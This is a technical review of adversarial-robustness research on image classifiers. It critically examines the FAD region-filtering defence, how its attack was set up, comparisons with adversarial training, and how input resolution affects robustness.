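| CIFAR-100 | 0.4 | 41.08 | 34.99 | 25.91 | 15.01 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.6 | 52.60 | 41.24 | 25.52 | 7.49 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.8 | 63.74 | 45.31 | 19.17 | 0.23 |
| ImageNet | 0.4 | 31.51 | 26.44 | 22.79 | 14.10 |
| ImageNet | 0.6 | 43.58 | 31.86 | 26.77 | 12.16 |
| ImageNet | 0.8 | 56.61 | 41.86 | 28.84 | 5.92 |

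Clean accuracy falls steadily as the filter gets stronger. An ordinary ResNet-18 without a filter reaches about 95% on CIFAR-10, so FAD lowers accuracy by roughly 5 points at r* = 0.8, 10 at r* = 0.6 and 17 at r* = 0.4. The network does better at r* = 0.8 than at the setting it trained on, so the benefit of extra detail in the images outweighs the harm from the mismatch with training.

At the large budget, robust accuracy decreases as r* increases on all three datasets, which Terzi and colleagues attribute to a weaker filter leaving more texture for the attacker. They give this as their summary of the attacks, but at the small budget the weakest filter has the highest robust accuracy on all three datasets, and on ImageNet it also leads at the medium budget. On CIFAR-100, r* = 0.5 is best at the medium budget, with 27.25% robust accuracy.

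The strongest filter, r* = 0.4, preserves a larger share of the network's clean accuracy under attack, but that accuracy is much lower to begin with. On CIFAR-100 at the small budget, the network keeps 85% of its 41.08% clean accuracy at r* = 0.4 and 71% of its 63.74% at r* = 0.8, which leaves it about 35% and 45% accurate respectively. The stronger filter gives higher accuracy only when the attack is powerful enough to seriously reduce accuracy with the weaker one. If accuracy falls in a straight line between the tested budgets, r* = 0.4 overtakes r* = 0.8 at an ℓ2 budget of about 1.2 on CIFAR-10, 1.6 on CIFAR-100 and 7.1 on ImageNet.

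Even beyond those budgets, the choice depends on how often attacks happen. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 2, moving from r* = 0.8 to r* = 0.4 gains 22 points on attacked images and loses 11 on clean ones, so overall accuracy improves only if more than about a third of the images are attacked. That threshold is 77% on CIFAR-100 with the same budget and 75% on ImageNet with a budget of 10. For sorting photographs that are mostly unattacked, the weak filter (r* = 0.8) would be better, unless a single successful attack could do a lot of harm.

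### The results for ℓ∞ attacks

Terzi and colleagues put a second set of results in an appendix, this time for ℓ∞ budgets from 8/255 to 32/255. For each budget, this table gives the highest robust accuracy at any filter strength, followed by the r* that produced it:

| ℓ∞ budget | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 74.28% (0.7) | 43.95% (0.8) | 26.83% (0.7) |
| 16/255 | 61.78% (0.5) | 30.63% (0.6) | 10.97% (0.4) |
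| 24/255 | 46.16% (0.4) | 23.21% (0.4) | 5.37% (0.4) |
| 32/255 | 33.79% (0.4) | 16.34% (0.4) | 2.75% (0.4) |

The best filter again gets stronger as the budget grows. At 8/255, the usual budget on CIFAR-10, the strongest filter is never the best, and on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet it is the worst of the five. At r* = 0.8, accuracy on CIFAR-10 drops from 44.86% at 16/255 to 1.17% at 24/255. At r* = 0.4, it drops only from 59.47% to 46.16% over the same range.

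The slow decline at r* = 0.4 is surprising. Averaging does not weaken a uniform shift in a region's colour, so at 32/255 an attacker can move almost every region up or down by 32 levels in every channel. The filter may still remove some of the resulting contrast by merging regions, but the attack may also have failed to find the right shifts.

### Differences that may be due to chance

Terzi and colleagues attacked only 30% of each test set because of limited computing power. For CIFAR-10, that is 3,000 images, which gives a margin of error of about 1.6 points for an accuracy near 74%. The four weaker filters all score between 73.18% and 74.48% at an ℓ2 budget of 1, too close together to rank. The choice of images can't easily explain the larger gap between 74.48% at r* = 0.8 and 70.15% at r* = 0.4.

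The clean accuracies show roughly how large this sampling error is. They involve no attack, so they should be identical in the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ tests, but at r* = 0.5 on CIFAR-10 they are 82.32% and 83.79%. Terzi and colleagues shuffled the test images, so the two tests probably used different ones. An error of this size doesn't affect the comparisons with adversarial training below, where most of the gaps are much larger.

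### How the attack worked

Ordinary BPDA takes one gradient step each time it runs the filter. Terzi and colleagues worried that a single step would be too small to create a patch of colour that survives filtering, so they put a second loop inside the first:

1. Run the real filter on the current image.
2. Attack the classifier with 20 steps of PGD, starting from the filtered image.
3. Apply the resulting change to the unfiltered image, as if the filter were the identity.
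4. Repeat 50 times.

They do not state the third step explicitly, but it follows from their use of the identity function for the backward pass. An attack on one image therefore takes 1,000 gradient steps but runs the filter only 50 times.

The inner loop is sensible because regions merge or split suddenly, and a larger change is more likely than a tiny one to push two regions past the limit. But the filter does not run during the 20 inner steps, so the attack can use its budget on patterns that the next run of the filter removes.

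Suppose a region of 100 pixels is a single colour after filtering, and the attacker has an ℓ∞ budget of 8 levels. The gradient indicates that 60 of the pixels should be raised and the other 40 lowered. After 20 inner steps, the attack may have moved every pixel by the full 8 levels in its indicated direction, and this pattern may fool the classifier. But when the filter then averages the region, the mean rises by only 1.6 levels. With a gradient averaged over the region, the attacker would have raised all 100 pixels and moved the mean by 8 levels.

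Athalye and colleagues found that BPDA becomes far less effective when the attacker omits the real filter from the forward pass. The inner loop omits the filter for 19 of its 20 steps, although the outer loop brings it back 50 times. More outer steps might have helped the attack, but Terzi and colleagues do not report tests with different numbers of steps or with several random starting points.

They also left out the C&W attack because they considered PGD with BPDA the strongest attack available to them, and they report no black-box attack. One would have helped check whether the identity approximated the filter's gradient well enough.

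The attack does pass one basic check. At r* = 0.8, accuracy on CIFAR-10 falls to zero at an ℓ2 budget of 4 and at an ℓ∞ budget of 32/255, and Terzi and colleagues say that it quickly approaches zero at the other settings as the budget grows. The attack is not stuck like the ten-step attack on BFNet. But an inefficient attack can also pass this check, because a large enough budget makes up for wasted changes.

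### Checking the scale of the budgets

A comparison with adversarial training is valid only if both tests measure the perturbation on the same scale. Many programs subtract the average colour from each image and divide by the standard deviation before passing it to the classifier. If the standard deviation is 0.25, a perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of 1 after this step has a norm of 0.25 on the original 0-to-1 scale.

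The published details suggest that the ℓ2 budgets use the 0–1 scale. Terzi and colleagues write their ℓ∞ budgets as fractions of 255, which is the usual notation for that scale, and IGE's colour threshold of 0.03 was also chosen for it. Some doubt remains because they do not say that the ℓ2 budgets use the same scale. If those budgets were four times smaller, FAD would be less robust than ordinary adversarial training instead of more robust.

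### Compared with adversarial training

MadryLab's *robustness*, a software library that Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues released in 2019, includes adversarially trained ResNet-50s and their accuracy under PGD. The public leaderboard RobustBench gives the best results for ℓ∞ attacks as of April 2026. For FAD, the table uses the r* that did best in each test. Clean accuracy is in brackets.

| Dataset and budget | FAD, ResNet-18 | Adversarial training | Source for adversarial training |
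|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 of 1 | 74.48% (89.55%) | 52.61% (81.62%) | MadryLab |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ of 8/255 | 74.28% (86.91%) | 53.29% (87.03%) | MadryLab |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ of 8/255 | 74.28% (86.91%) | 73.71% (93.68%) | RobustBench, best network |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ of 8/255 | 43.95% (63.22%) | 42.66% (75.22%) | RobustBench, best network |
| ImageNet, ℓ2 of 3 | 41.86% (56.61%) | 35.09% (57.90%) | MadryLab |
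| ImageNet, ℓ∞ of 8/255 | 26.83% (49.65%) | 19.52% (47.91%) | MadryLab |

FAD has the higher robust accuracy in every row. At an ℓ2 budget of 1 on CIFAR-10, even its worst setting reaches 70.15%, more than 17 points above a larger network trained on attacks of that size. MadryLab did not tune its training settings and estimates that tuning them would add a few points, which would not close the gap.

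The results at 8/255 are even harder to believe. FAD slightly beats the best network on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard, which Bartoldson and colleagues trained with 300 million synthetic images. Networks of about FAD's size do much worse on RobustBench. The best of them, trained with 100 million synthetic images, has 58.50% robust accuracy. On CIFAR-100, the best RobustBench network of this size reaches 28.88%, compared with 43.95% for FAD.

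A weak attack is a much more likely explanation for these figures than real robustness, because many other filters lost nearly all their apparent robustness once someone attacked them properly. If the figures were right, ten epochs of fine-tuning on smoothed images in 2021 would have improved a small network's robustness more than several years of work on adversarial training had.

Researchers have also checked the attacks behind the two columns to different degrees. When MadryLab raised the number of PGD steps from 20 to 100, accuracy at the ℓ2 budget of 1 fell only from 52.72% to 52.61%. AutoAttack, which adds a black-box attack and other variations, lowers the same library's ℓ∞ result from 53.29% to 49.25%. For its ℓ2 network at a budget of 0.5, an older edition of the leaderboard, RobustBench's *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness*, gives 69.24% under AutoAttack, compared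 with 70.11% under PGD. Stronger attacks therefore lower the accuracy of adversarially trained networks by only a few points, but nobody has reported a comparable test for FAD.

### How much a better attack could matter

The published results allow a rough estimate of what would happen if the attack were more efficient. Suppose a better attack needed only half the budget to do the same damage. FAD's accuracy at a budget of 1 would then be no higher than its published accuracy at a budget of 2. For r* = 0.6 on CIFAR-10:

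| Budget the better attack needs, relative to the published one | Accuracy at ℓ2 of 1 | Accuracy at ℓ∞ of 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 73.18% | 74.12% |
| Half | 49.80% | 59.70% |
| A third | 18.26% | 40.40% |
| A quarter | 4.39% | 18.62% |

An attack twice as efficient would put FAD below MadryLab's network at an ℓ2 budget of 1. In the earlier example of a region with four pixels, averaging the gradient doubled the shift in the region's colour under an ℓ∞ budget, and in the example above with 100 pixels the shift grew fivefold. The gain would vary across the many regions of a real image, so these examples don't predict the actual result, but they show that a plausible fault in the attack could account for FAD's entire lead.

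### FAD and the leaderboard's rules

*RobustBench* accepts only defences that meet three conditions. The gradient with respect to the input must generally be non-zero, the defence must not use randomness when classifying an image, and it must not solve an optimisation problem for each image. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues argue that defences that break these rules often make gradient-based attacks harder without making the network much more robust. The rules also let them test every accepted defence with the same automatic attack instead of designing a new one each time.

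FAD may not meet these conditions. Its filter is a separate program that passes no gradient back to the attacker. An evaluator could supply the region-averaged gradient, which is generally non-zero and is exact while the regions stay fixed, but it would not account for regions merging or splitting. If the ImageNet tests included the optional smoothing for large images, FAD failed the third condition in those tests. This does not prove that FAD is weak, but a standard run of AutoAttack might not show whether it is.

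The standard AutoAttack test can overestimate robustness. The k-winners-take-all defence, which produces sudden jumps somewhat like those of region merging, had 18.50% accuracy under AutoAttack, but the RobustBench leaderboard lists its best-known robust accuracy as 7.40%. One more run of a gradient attack and 30 runs of Square Attack, a black-box method, had found adversarial examples that the standard test missed. An adaptive attack reduced the accuracy of a different network with the same defence to 0.16%.

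Standard attacks can miss adversarial examples even when the jumps are less severe. MeanSparse modifies an adversarially trained network to filter out small variations in its internal values. Its accuracy was 75.28% under AutoAttack, which would have topped the CIFAR-10 leaderboard, but BPDA reduced this to 73.10%. Adversarial examples made on a separate network lowered the accuracy of another defence, based on differential equations, from 71.28% to 64.20%.

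### Later work on filters

No independent team appears to have replicated or attacked FAD. The University of Padova's record of the 2024 journal version lists one citation in the Scopus database of academic papers, so the lack of a published attack is probably due more to a lack of attention than to the difficulty of breaking the defence.

In the abstract of that version, Terzi and colleagues write that FAD "prevents attackers from creating malicious patterns that can deceive image classifiers". Their 2021 results contradict this as a general claim. At r* = 0.8, attackers with a large enough budget deceived the CIFAR-10 classifier on every image. An ℓ2 budget of 2 was enough to deceive it on more than half of all images in most settings.

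Stalder, Grewe and colleagues, who studied a related filter, make smaller claims for filtering. In *A Combination of Noise and Bilateral Filters Achieve Supralinear and Scalable Adversarial Robustness in CNNs* (2026), they describe the gains from filtering alone, or from random noise alone, as modest. Their defence adds independent random noise to every pixel and then applies a bilateral filter several times. They chose repeated bilateral filtering because it worked best in their tests, reducing noise while keeping edges sharp.

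They explain geometrically why they combine the filter with noise. Natural images make up a small part of all possible grids of pixels, and an ideal filter pushes an altered image back towards that part. It therefore cancels perturbations that make an image look unnatural, but not those that turn it into another natural-looking image. Noise blurs the distinction between nearby images, so it stops a different set of perturbations. An attacker who faces both defences has to find a perturbation that survives both.

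The same reasoning applies to FAD. If IGE works as intended, the perturbations that remain are changes to the colours and outlines of whole regions, so a good test has to search for these. Because Stalder and colleagues use noise, the attacker would also have to average over many random runs, so a reliable test takes more computation.

### A stronger test of FAD

A better test would run the real filter at every gradient step. For the backward pass, the attacker would average the gradient over each region IGE had just produced. Each step would then shift whole regions, and rerunning the filter would show whether any had merged or split. The attacker could compare the results after 50, 200 and 1,000 steps.

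The attacker would combine this with the searches described earlier, which try region-sized changes and merges that are close to happening, and would keep each change that brings the classifier closer to an error.

Terzi and colleagues use the same classifier at every r*, which makes a transfer test unusually simple. An attacker can make adversarial examples at r* = 0.8, where BPDA works well, and try them at r* = 0.4. At an ℓ∞ budget of 32/255, the attack at r* = 0.8 fooled the CIFAR-10 classifier on every image, while the direct attack at r* = 0.4 left 33.79% of images correctly classified. If many of the examples made at r* = 0.8 also worked at r* = 0.4, the direct attack must have missed them.

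In a small demonstration of why evaluators should combine attacks, Croce and colleagues tested an adversarially trained network on 50 CIFAR-10 images. The network classified 46 correctly without an attack. An improved version of PGD fooled it on 19 of these, and a second version with a different loss fooled it on one of the remaining 27. The network therefore still classified 26 of the 50 images correctly, an accuracy of 52%, compared with 58% under plain PGD alone.

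Testing 500 images would be enough to answer the open question of whether FAD's accuracy falls by tens of points, because the margin of error would be less than 5 points. An attack with 1,000 steps per image would need 500,000 runs of the filter for each setting, or about 14 hours if each run took a tenth of a second. The published test needed about 150,000 runs for each setting on CIFAR-10.

To tell whether region merging itself helps, an evaluator should also test two networks of the same size, one a ResNet-18 fine-tuned behind a simple blur and the other a ResNet-18 with adversarial training and no filter. If FAD did no better than the blur under the stronger attack, the region graph would add little beyond ordinary smoothing. The evaluator should report the pixel scale, the size of each merging step and whether the filter runs three or four rounds at r* = 0.6, since each could change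 the result.

### Training on filtered images to resist corruption

Terzi and colleagues also used IGE outside adversarial defence. They trained a ResNet-18 on the original CIFAR-10 images and copies filtered at r* = 0.6, then tested it on unfiltered images with 15 kinds of corruption, such as blur, noise and fog, at five levels of severity. The network runs without the filter after training, so this use avoids IGE's slow running time.

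Accuracy on clean images fell from roughly 95% to 93.3%. These are some of the results at the highest level of severity:

| Corruption | Ordinary training | With filtered images added | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixelation | 44.40% | 86.69% | +42.3 |
| Glass blur | 47.08% | 78.08% | +31.0 |
| Defocus blur | 62.77% | 88.35% | +25.6 |
| Gaussian noise | 28.78% | 47.79% | +19.0 |
| Impulse noise | 26.59% | 28.72% | +2.1 |
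| Brightness | 92.55% | 90.40% | −2.2 |
| Contrast | 56.06% | 53.87% | −2.2 |
| Fog | 79.07% | 69.08% | −10.0 |

Accuracy improves most on corruptions that destroy fine detail, as expected of a network that has learned to recognise objects without it. Averaged over all 15 corruptions at this level, accuracy rises from 62.0% to 73.5%.

Terzi and colleagues say that the new network is almost always more accurate than the ordinary one. In their results, it is ahead in 49 of the 75 combinations of corruption and severity. It is more accurate on 12 of the 15 corruptions at the highest severity, but on only 5 at the lowest. Glass blur accounts for all of the 2-point average gain at the lowest severity.

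Results for fog, contrast and brightness are worse at every level. Fog and low contrast bring the colours of neighbouring areas closer together, and IGE treats areas of similar colour as one. A network trained on its output may therefore learn to rely less on faint boundaries, which are the only ones left in heavy fog. Adversarially trained networks have the same weakness to a greater degree. In a test by Croce and colleagues on 1,000 images with the heaviest fog, an ordinary network had 74.4% accuracy, while three adversarially trained ones had 22.0% to 38.8%.

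The corruption results are more trustworthy than the robustness results because they don't depend on the quality of an attack, and the corrupted images are the same whatever defence the network uses. However, Terzi and colleagues compared their network only with one trained on the original images. Adding blurred copies to the training set might have produced much of the same improvement, particularly for pixelation and blur. They also did not report how their network from this comparison performs under an adversarial attack.

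## How the pixel resolution of the input changes robustness

Pixel resolution is the height and width, in pixels, of the classifier's input image. Lowering the filter resolution, r*, reduces the number of regions but not the number of pixels, whereas shrinking a photograph from 400 × 400 to 64 × 64 reduces the number of pixels by a factor of about 39.

The two settings interact because IGE measures region size in pixels. For example, with steps of 0.1, a ten-pixel dot at a colour distance of 0.20 from a large background merges at r = 0.8, where the limit for its size is 0.228. Doubling the picture's height and width by copying every pixel gives the dot 40 pixels. Its limit at r = 0.8 is then only 0.129, so it stays separate until r = 0.6.

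FAD's published results can't isolate the effect of pixel resolution, because its CIFAR-10 and ImageNet experiments also differ in their subjects, number of classes and perturbation budgets. Other researchers have directly studied whether classifiers are more robust on smaller images.

### Why larger images might be easier to attack

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, treat an image with n values as a point in an n-dimensional cube with sides of length 1. In such a cube, nearly every point lies close to any set that fills at least half the volume. Suppose a classifier assigns a certain label to no more than half the cube. For a random image of that class, the probability that the classifier already gets it wrong, or gets it wrong after some change of ℓ2 size ε or less, is at least

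$$1 - U\,\frac{e^{-\pi\varepsilon^2}}{2\pi\varepsilon}$$

Here U is the highest density of the class's images anywhere in the cube, and U = 1 means the images are spread evenly. When U = 1 and ε = 1, the probability is above 99% however many values the image has. A change of size 1 spread evenly over a colour image moves each value by 4.6 levels out of 255 at 32 × 32, but by only 0.66 levels at 224 × 224.

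The argument works only if U stays small as images grow. Neighbouring pixels in photographs tend to be alike, so real images occupy a tiny part of the cube and U can be enormous. Shafahi and colleagues illustrated this by enlarging MNIST digits, replacing each pixel with a b × b block of copies. Adversarial examples are unavoidable at distance ε on the original digits exactly when they are unavoidable at distance bε on the enlarged ones. Each changed pixel now appears b² times, which multiplies the distance by b, so enlarging an image does not make adversarial examples harder to avoid.

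Ordinary networks became much easier to fool on the enlarged digits, but adversarially trained ones tolerated about twice the distance each time the width doubled, as the theorem predicts. Shafahi and colleagues also compared 56 × 56 digits (3,136 values) with CIFAR-10 images (3,072 values). The CIFAR-10 classifiers were far more vulnerable, so the complexity of the images seems to matter more than their size.

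Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, attribute the effect of resolution to the networks rather than the images. A neuron with d inputs usually starts training with weights of typical size 1/√d, which keeps its output on the same scale for any d. By the earlier calculation for a weighted sum, an ℓ∞ attacker can then change the output by about d × ε/√d, or ε√d. Going from 32 × 32 to 224 × 224 pixels multiplies d by 49 and the effect of the attack by 7.

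They proved that the same growth holds for a wide range of networks at the start of training, although the proof does not cover the shortcut connections in ResNets. To test whether it persists after training, they enlarged CIFAR-10 images to 64, 128 and 256 pixels per side by copying pixels, and trained separate networks at each size. Vulnerability still grew with image size, but adversarial training weakened the trend and, when strong enough, removed it. These tests allowed changes of only 0.08% of the pixel range, about a fifth of one intensity level, so they are weak evidence about larger limits such as 8/255.

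### The same pictures at four sizes

Copying pixels adds no detail, so an enlarged thumbnail is a poor substitute for a large photograph. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, started with large images and shrank them to 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels per side. They used three datasets:

- VegSeed has 4,500 photographs of vegetable seeds in 15 classes.
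- Food-30 has 15,000 photographs of 30 kinds of food.
- ResynthDB has 17,411 AI-generated images, and the task is to name which of ten generators made each one.

The study tested four kinds of network: MobileNet, EfficientNet, ResNet-50, and a small classifier on top of CLIP, a large pretrained image model. Each was trained in four separate ways: ordinary training, adversarial training, training on images cleaned by JPEG compression, and training on images cleaned by a denoising network. With three datasets and four image sizes, that made 192 trained networks.

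The attack was PGD with a limit so large that it had no effect. It took small steps and stopped as soon as the label changed, which gave an estimate of the smallest successful perturbation for each image. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues measured its size by the mean squared error, the average of the squared changes to the image's values. They then found the error at which the attack succeeded on 90% of the images that the network had originally classified correctly. The table gives this error in millionths for the most robust network at each size:

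| Dataset | 64 pixels | 128 pixels | 256 pixels | 400 pixels | Fall from 64 to 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | 667 | 100 | 73.6 | 43.2 | 15-fold |
| Food-30 | 316 | 149 | 86.5 | 56.8 | 6-fold |
| ResynthDB | 71.1 | 37.5 | 6.48 | 3.08 | 23-fold |

On all three datasets, attacks needed less change per value to succeed on larger images, but clean accuracy tended to rise with image size.

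The Food-30 figures are the easiest to interpret because an adversarially trained ResNet-50 was the most robust network at every size. On ResynthDB, the most robust network changed from MobileNet to EfficientNet and then to CLIP, so the best results there don't show how badly some networks did. The error for the adversarially trained MobileNet fell by a factor of 342.

CLIP resizes every image to 224 × 224, so the network had the same number of inputs in all four tests. Its error on Food-30 without a defence still fell from 3.99 to 0.61 millionths as the pictures got larger. The usual explanation, that the network's input grows, can't account for this fall, but the extra detail in the larger pictures might.

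Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues also checked the assumption behind the bound of Shafahi and colleagues. They estimated the volume of a box around each class at image sizes from 32 to 96 pixels. For VegSeed, the typical side of this box shrank from about 0.45 to 0.05, so larger images were more crowded together. Even with the 32-pixel estimate, the bound guarantees nothing until the mean squared error reaches about 0.25, equivalent to changing every pixel value by half its full range. The box sizes are rough because estimating them required up to 100 altered copies of each photograph. Still, that threshold is far too high for the bound to explain attacks with errors below 0.001.

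### Did the attack pass through the filters?

Two of the four kinds of training put a filter in front of the classifier, so this study could also bear on defences like FAD. These are the errors for ResNet-50 on Food-30, again in millionths:

| Defence | 64 pixels | 400 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.5 | 1.72 |
| JPEG compression | 18.6 | 1.21 |
| Denoising | 19.2 | 2.63 |
| Adversarial training | 316 | 56.8 |

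The filters made little difference, and JPEG compression was slightly worse than no defence at 400 pixels. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues do not state whether PGD ran the JPEG or denoising step during its search, or how it obtained a gradient through JPEG's rounding. If the attack skipped the filter, the figures apply only to a classifier trained on cleaned images. If it ran the filter but used a poor gradient, the figures overstate how robust the filter is.

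This uncertainty affects one of the main results, because the most robust ResynthDB network at 400 pixels was CLIP with JPEG compression. The best adversarially trained network at that size had an error of 1.49 millionths, and using it instead would make the fall 48-fold rather than 23-fold. The Food-30 trend does not depend on the filters.

### Error per value and total distance

Mean squared error and ℓ2 distance can give opposite answers about which image is safer. If γ is the mean squared error and n is the number of values in the image, then

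$$\varepsilon_2 = \sqrt{n\gamma}$$

A colour image has 12,288 values at 64 × 64 pixels and 480,000 at 400 × 400. For the most robust Food-30 network:

| Pixels per side | Mean squared error | Typical change, in levels out of 255 | ℓ2 distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 3.16 × 10⁻⁴ | 4.5 | 1.97 |
| 128 | 1.49 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.1 | 2.71 |
| 256 | 8.65 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.4 | 4.12 |
| 400 | 5.68 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.9 | 5.22 |

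The attacker changes each value less at 400 pixels than at 64, but the larger image has 39 times as many values, so the total ℓ2 distance rises. With an ℓ2 budget of 3, the attacker could reach 90% success at 64 and 128 pixels but not at 256 or 400.

When the input resolution increases from 64 × 64 to 400 × 400 pixels, the ℓ2 distance rises if the mean squared error falls less than 39-fold. For some networks, the error fell by more than that. On ResynthDB, the ℓ2 distance for an undefended ResNet-50 dropped from 0.29 to 0.16, so the larger images were easier to attack by both measures.

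Mean squared error better indicates how visible a perturbation is, because a given error corresponds to the same signal-to-noise ratio at every image size. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues recommend scaling ℓ2 budgets with √d for this reason. By that rule, an ℓ2 budget of 1 on CIFAR-10 corresponds to 7 on a 224 × 224 image. If Terzi and colleagues used ImageNet images of that size, two of their three ℓ2 budgets on ImageNet, 3 and 5, were smaller per input value than their smallest budget on CIFAR-10.

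### When a larger image helps

Adversarially trained networks can become more accurate under attack when given larger images than they were trained on. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, Singh, Croce and Hein (2023) trained networks on 224 × 224 images with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, then tested them at other sizes without retraining. All eight networks in their main comparison did best at 256 or 288 pixels.

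The table shows one of the largest, a convolutional network called ConvNeXt-B. The figures in brackets give robust accuracy as a share of clean accuracy, which is the proportion of correctly classified images that the attack failed to change:

| Pixels per side | Clean accuracy | Accuracy at 4/255 | Accuracy at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 192 | 74.1% | 53.0% (71.5%) | 29.5% (39.8%) |
| 224 | 75.9% | 56.1% (73.9%) | 30.4% (40.1%) |
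| 256 | 76.9% | 57.3% (74.5%) | 31.0% (40.3%) |
| 288 | 77.7% | 57.2% (73.6%) | 29.8% (38.4%) |
| 320 | 77.2% | 56.6% (73.3%) | 27.9% (36.1%) |

Raising the input resolution from 224 to 288 pixels increased the network's accuracy on clean images, but the attack also changed a larger share of the correct labels. At a budget of 4/255 that share grew only slightly, so robust accuracy still rose. At 8/255 the increase outweighed the gain in clean accuracy, and robust accuracy fell below its value at 224 pixels.

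This is compatible with the findings of Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues. They counted only images that the network had classified correctly, so an improvement in clean accuracy could not offset a more effective attack. Their pixel counts also covered a 39-fold range, whereas going from 224 to 288 pixels per side increases the pixel count by only 65%. They measured the perturbation needed for 90% attack success, while Singh and colleagues fixed the perturbation budget at a level that left most of the correct labels unchanged. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues note that at very small perturbations, the networks for larger images may be more accurate overall.

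Singh and colleagues also tested ℓ2 attacks, with a budget proportional to the image's width. Higher resolution improved robustness only marginally against these attacks. They point out that no choice of ℓ2 budget makes the comparison entirely fair. A fixed budget allows less change per pixel value on average as the image grows, while a scaled budget lets the attacker concentrate a larger total change in a few pixels.

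### Shrinking the image as a defence

A defender could shrink a large photograph before classifying it. The attacker would still control the full-size version, so the protection depends on the shrinking method.

Shrinking an image by averaging each b × b block into one pixel reduces the ℓ2 norm of an attacker's change to at most 1/b of its original value and does not raise its mean squared error. An attacker needs a mean squared error of 3.16 × 10⁻⁴ to succeed 90% of the time against the 64-pixel Food-30 network. If a defender shrank 400-pixel photographs this way for that network, the attacker would need at least that much error in the large photograph, compared with 5.68 × 10⁻⁵ against the network trained at 400 pixels. Like region filtering, averaging gives no protection against an ℓ∞ attacker who shifts whole blocks.

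A cruder resizing method would lose this advantage. Bilinear interpolation without prior blurring calculates each new pixel from only the four nearest pixels in the original, so shrinking an image from 400 to 64 pixels per side uses at most 16,384 of its 160,000 pixels. The attacker can leave the rest unchanged, which reduces the error they need to roughly a tenth of the figure for averaging, or less. The resulting error, about 3 × 10⁻⁵, is below what the 400-pixel network requires.

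Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues did not test this defence, because they attacked each network with images at its own input size. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues ran a closer test on about 80,000 ImageNet photographs of 256 × 256 pixels, sorted into 12 broad classes. Adversarial training gave much better combinations of accuracy and robustness on the full-size photographs than on shrunken copies. Shrinking discards useful detail along with unreliable detail, whereas an adversarially trained network can learn to ignore only the unreliable detail.

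### Combining several resolutions

A classifier can also take an image at several resolutions at once, so that an attacker has to fool it at every resolution. In *Ensemble everything everywhere*, Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) shrank each CIFAR image to 16, 8 and 4 pixels per side, enlarged the copies back to 32, and stacked them with the original. They added random noise and small random shifts in position, contrast and colour to every copy. A ResNet-152 then classified the whole stack.

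They also trained a small classifier on each of several layers inside the network, because an attack that changes the final layer's answer often has less effect on earlier ones. A rule called CrossMax combines the results. It subtracts each layer's highest score from all of that layer's scores, so a single overconfident layer can't dominate, and then subtracts each class's highest score across the layers. For each class, it returns the kth highest score that remains, which is the third highest in the released program.

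Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported about 72% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 without adversarial training, under AutoAttack with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. When they altered images to raise the score of a chosen class, the results contained recognisable features of that class. They took this as further evidence of robustness, on the hypothesis that a network is robust if its adversarial examples make sense to people.

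Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) found severe gradient masking in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*. The random changes made the loss jump between runs, and CrossMax made it even harder to follow. As a check, they also retrained the network's last layer so that every image was certain to have an adversarial example nearby. The original attack found one in only 60% of cases, so it was too weak to measure robustness.

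Their main improvement was to replace CrossMax with a plain average, attack that easier version, and try the resulting images on the real defence. The next table gives accuracy as they strengthened the attack:

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Attack computed without CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
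| With gradients averaged over random draws | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| With more steps, more draws and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Best of this and a second attack | 10.9% | 13.6% |

These results come from 100 images per dataset, which is enough to establish a drop of this size. Zhang and colleagues used the released code to train the networks they attacked, because the larger networks behind the 72% figure were not public. The defence still produced recognisable features while failing on most images, so those features were poor evidence of robustness.

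An earlier version of the re-evaluation used perturbations up to ten times larger than the budget allowed, because each stage of the attack measured its limit from the previous stage's output. Fort found the bug. For the corrected version, Zhang and colleagues saved the PGD images to disk and tested them with a separate program, a precaution that would suit any multi-stage attack on FAD.

An attacker can use a single pattern to perturb several resolutions at once. If shrinking averages the pixels, each pixel of the 4 × 4 copy covers an 8 × 8 block of the original. A pattern that is uniform within those blocks survives at all four sizes, and an ℓ∞ attacker can shift each block by the full 8/255. Fort and Lakshminarayanan themselves attacked large models that process both images and text, using perturbations made by adding patterns of different resolutions.

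### What carries over to region filtering

Results for smaller photographs don't apply directly to lower values of r*, because the attacker still controls every pixel of the original image even when r* is lower. The enlarged images are a closer comparison, because their blocks of identical pixels resemble IGE's flat regions.

The reasoning of Simon-Gabriel and colleagues suggests that region filtering gives some protection to a network at the start of training. If the filter leaves p fixed regions of equal size, the random weights within each region partly cancel, and an ℓ∞ attacker who shifts every region by ε changes the output by about ε√p instead of ε√d. With 100 pixels per region, the attack's effect is ten times smaller, the same factor that Fawzi and colleagues' formula gives for random directions.

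Training can remove this advantage, because a network that learns from flat regions can give neighbouring pixels weights of the same sign. Ilyas and colleagues found similar gradients at neighbouring pixels, which suggests that this already happens in ordinary classifiers. The attacker can also move IGE's boundaries, but not the fixed blocks of a shrunken image.

Testing the two kinds of resolution separately would require the same photographs at several pixel sizes, with IGE adjusted for each size. If an image becomes b times wider and higher, β should be multiplied by b² and α divided by b². The ten-pixel dot and its 40-pixel copy would then merge in the same round, and any remaining difference in robustness between an image and its enlarged copy would come from the classifier.
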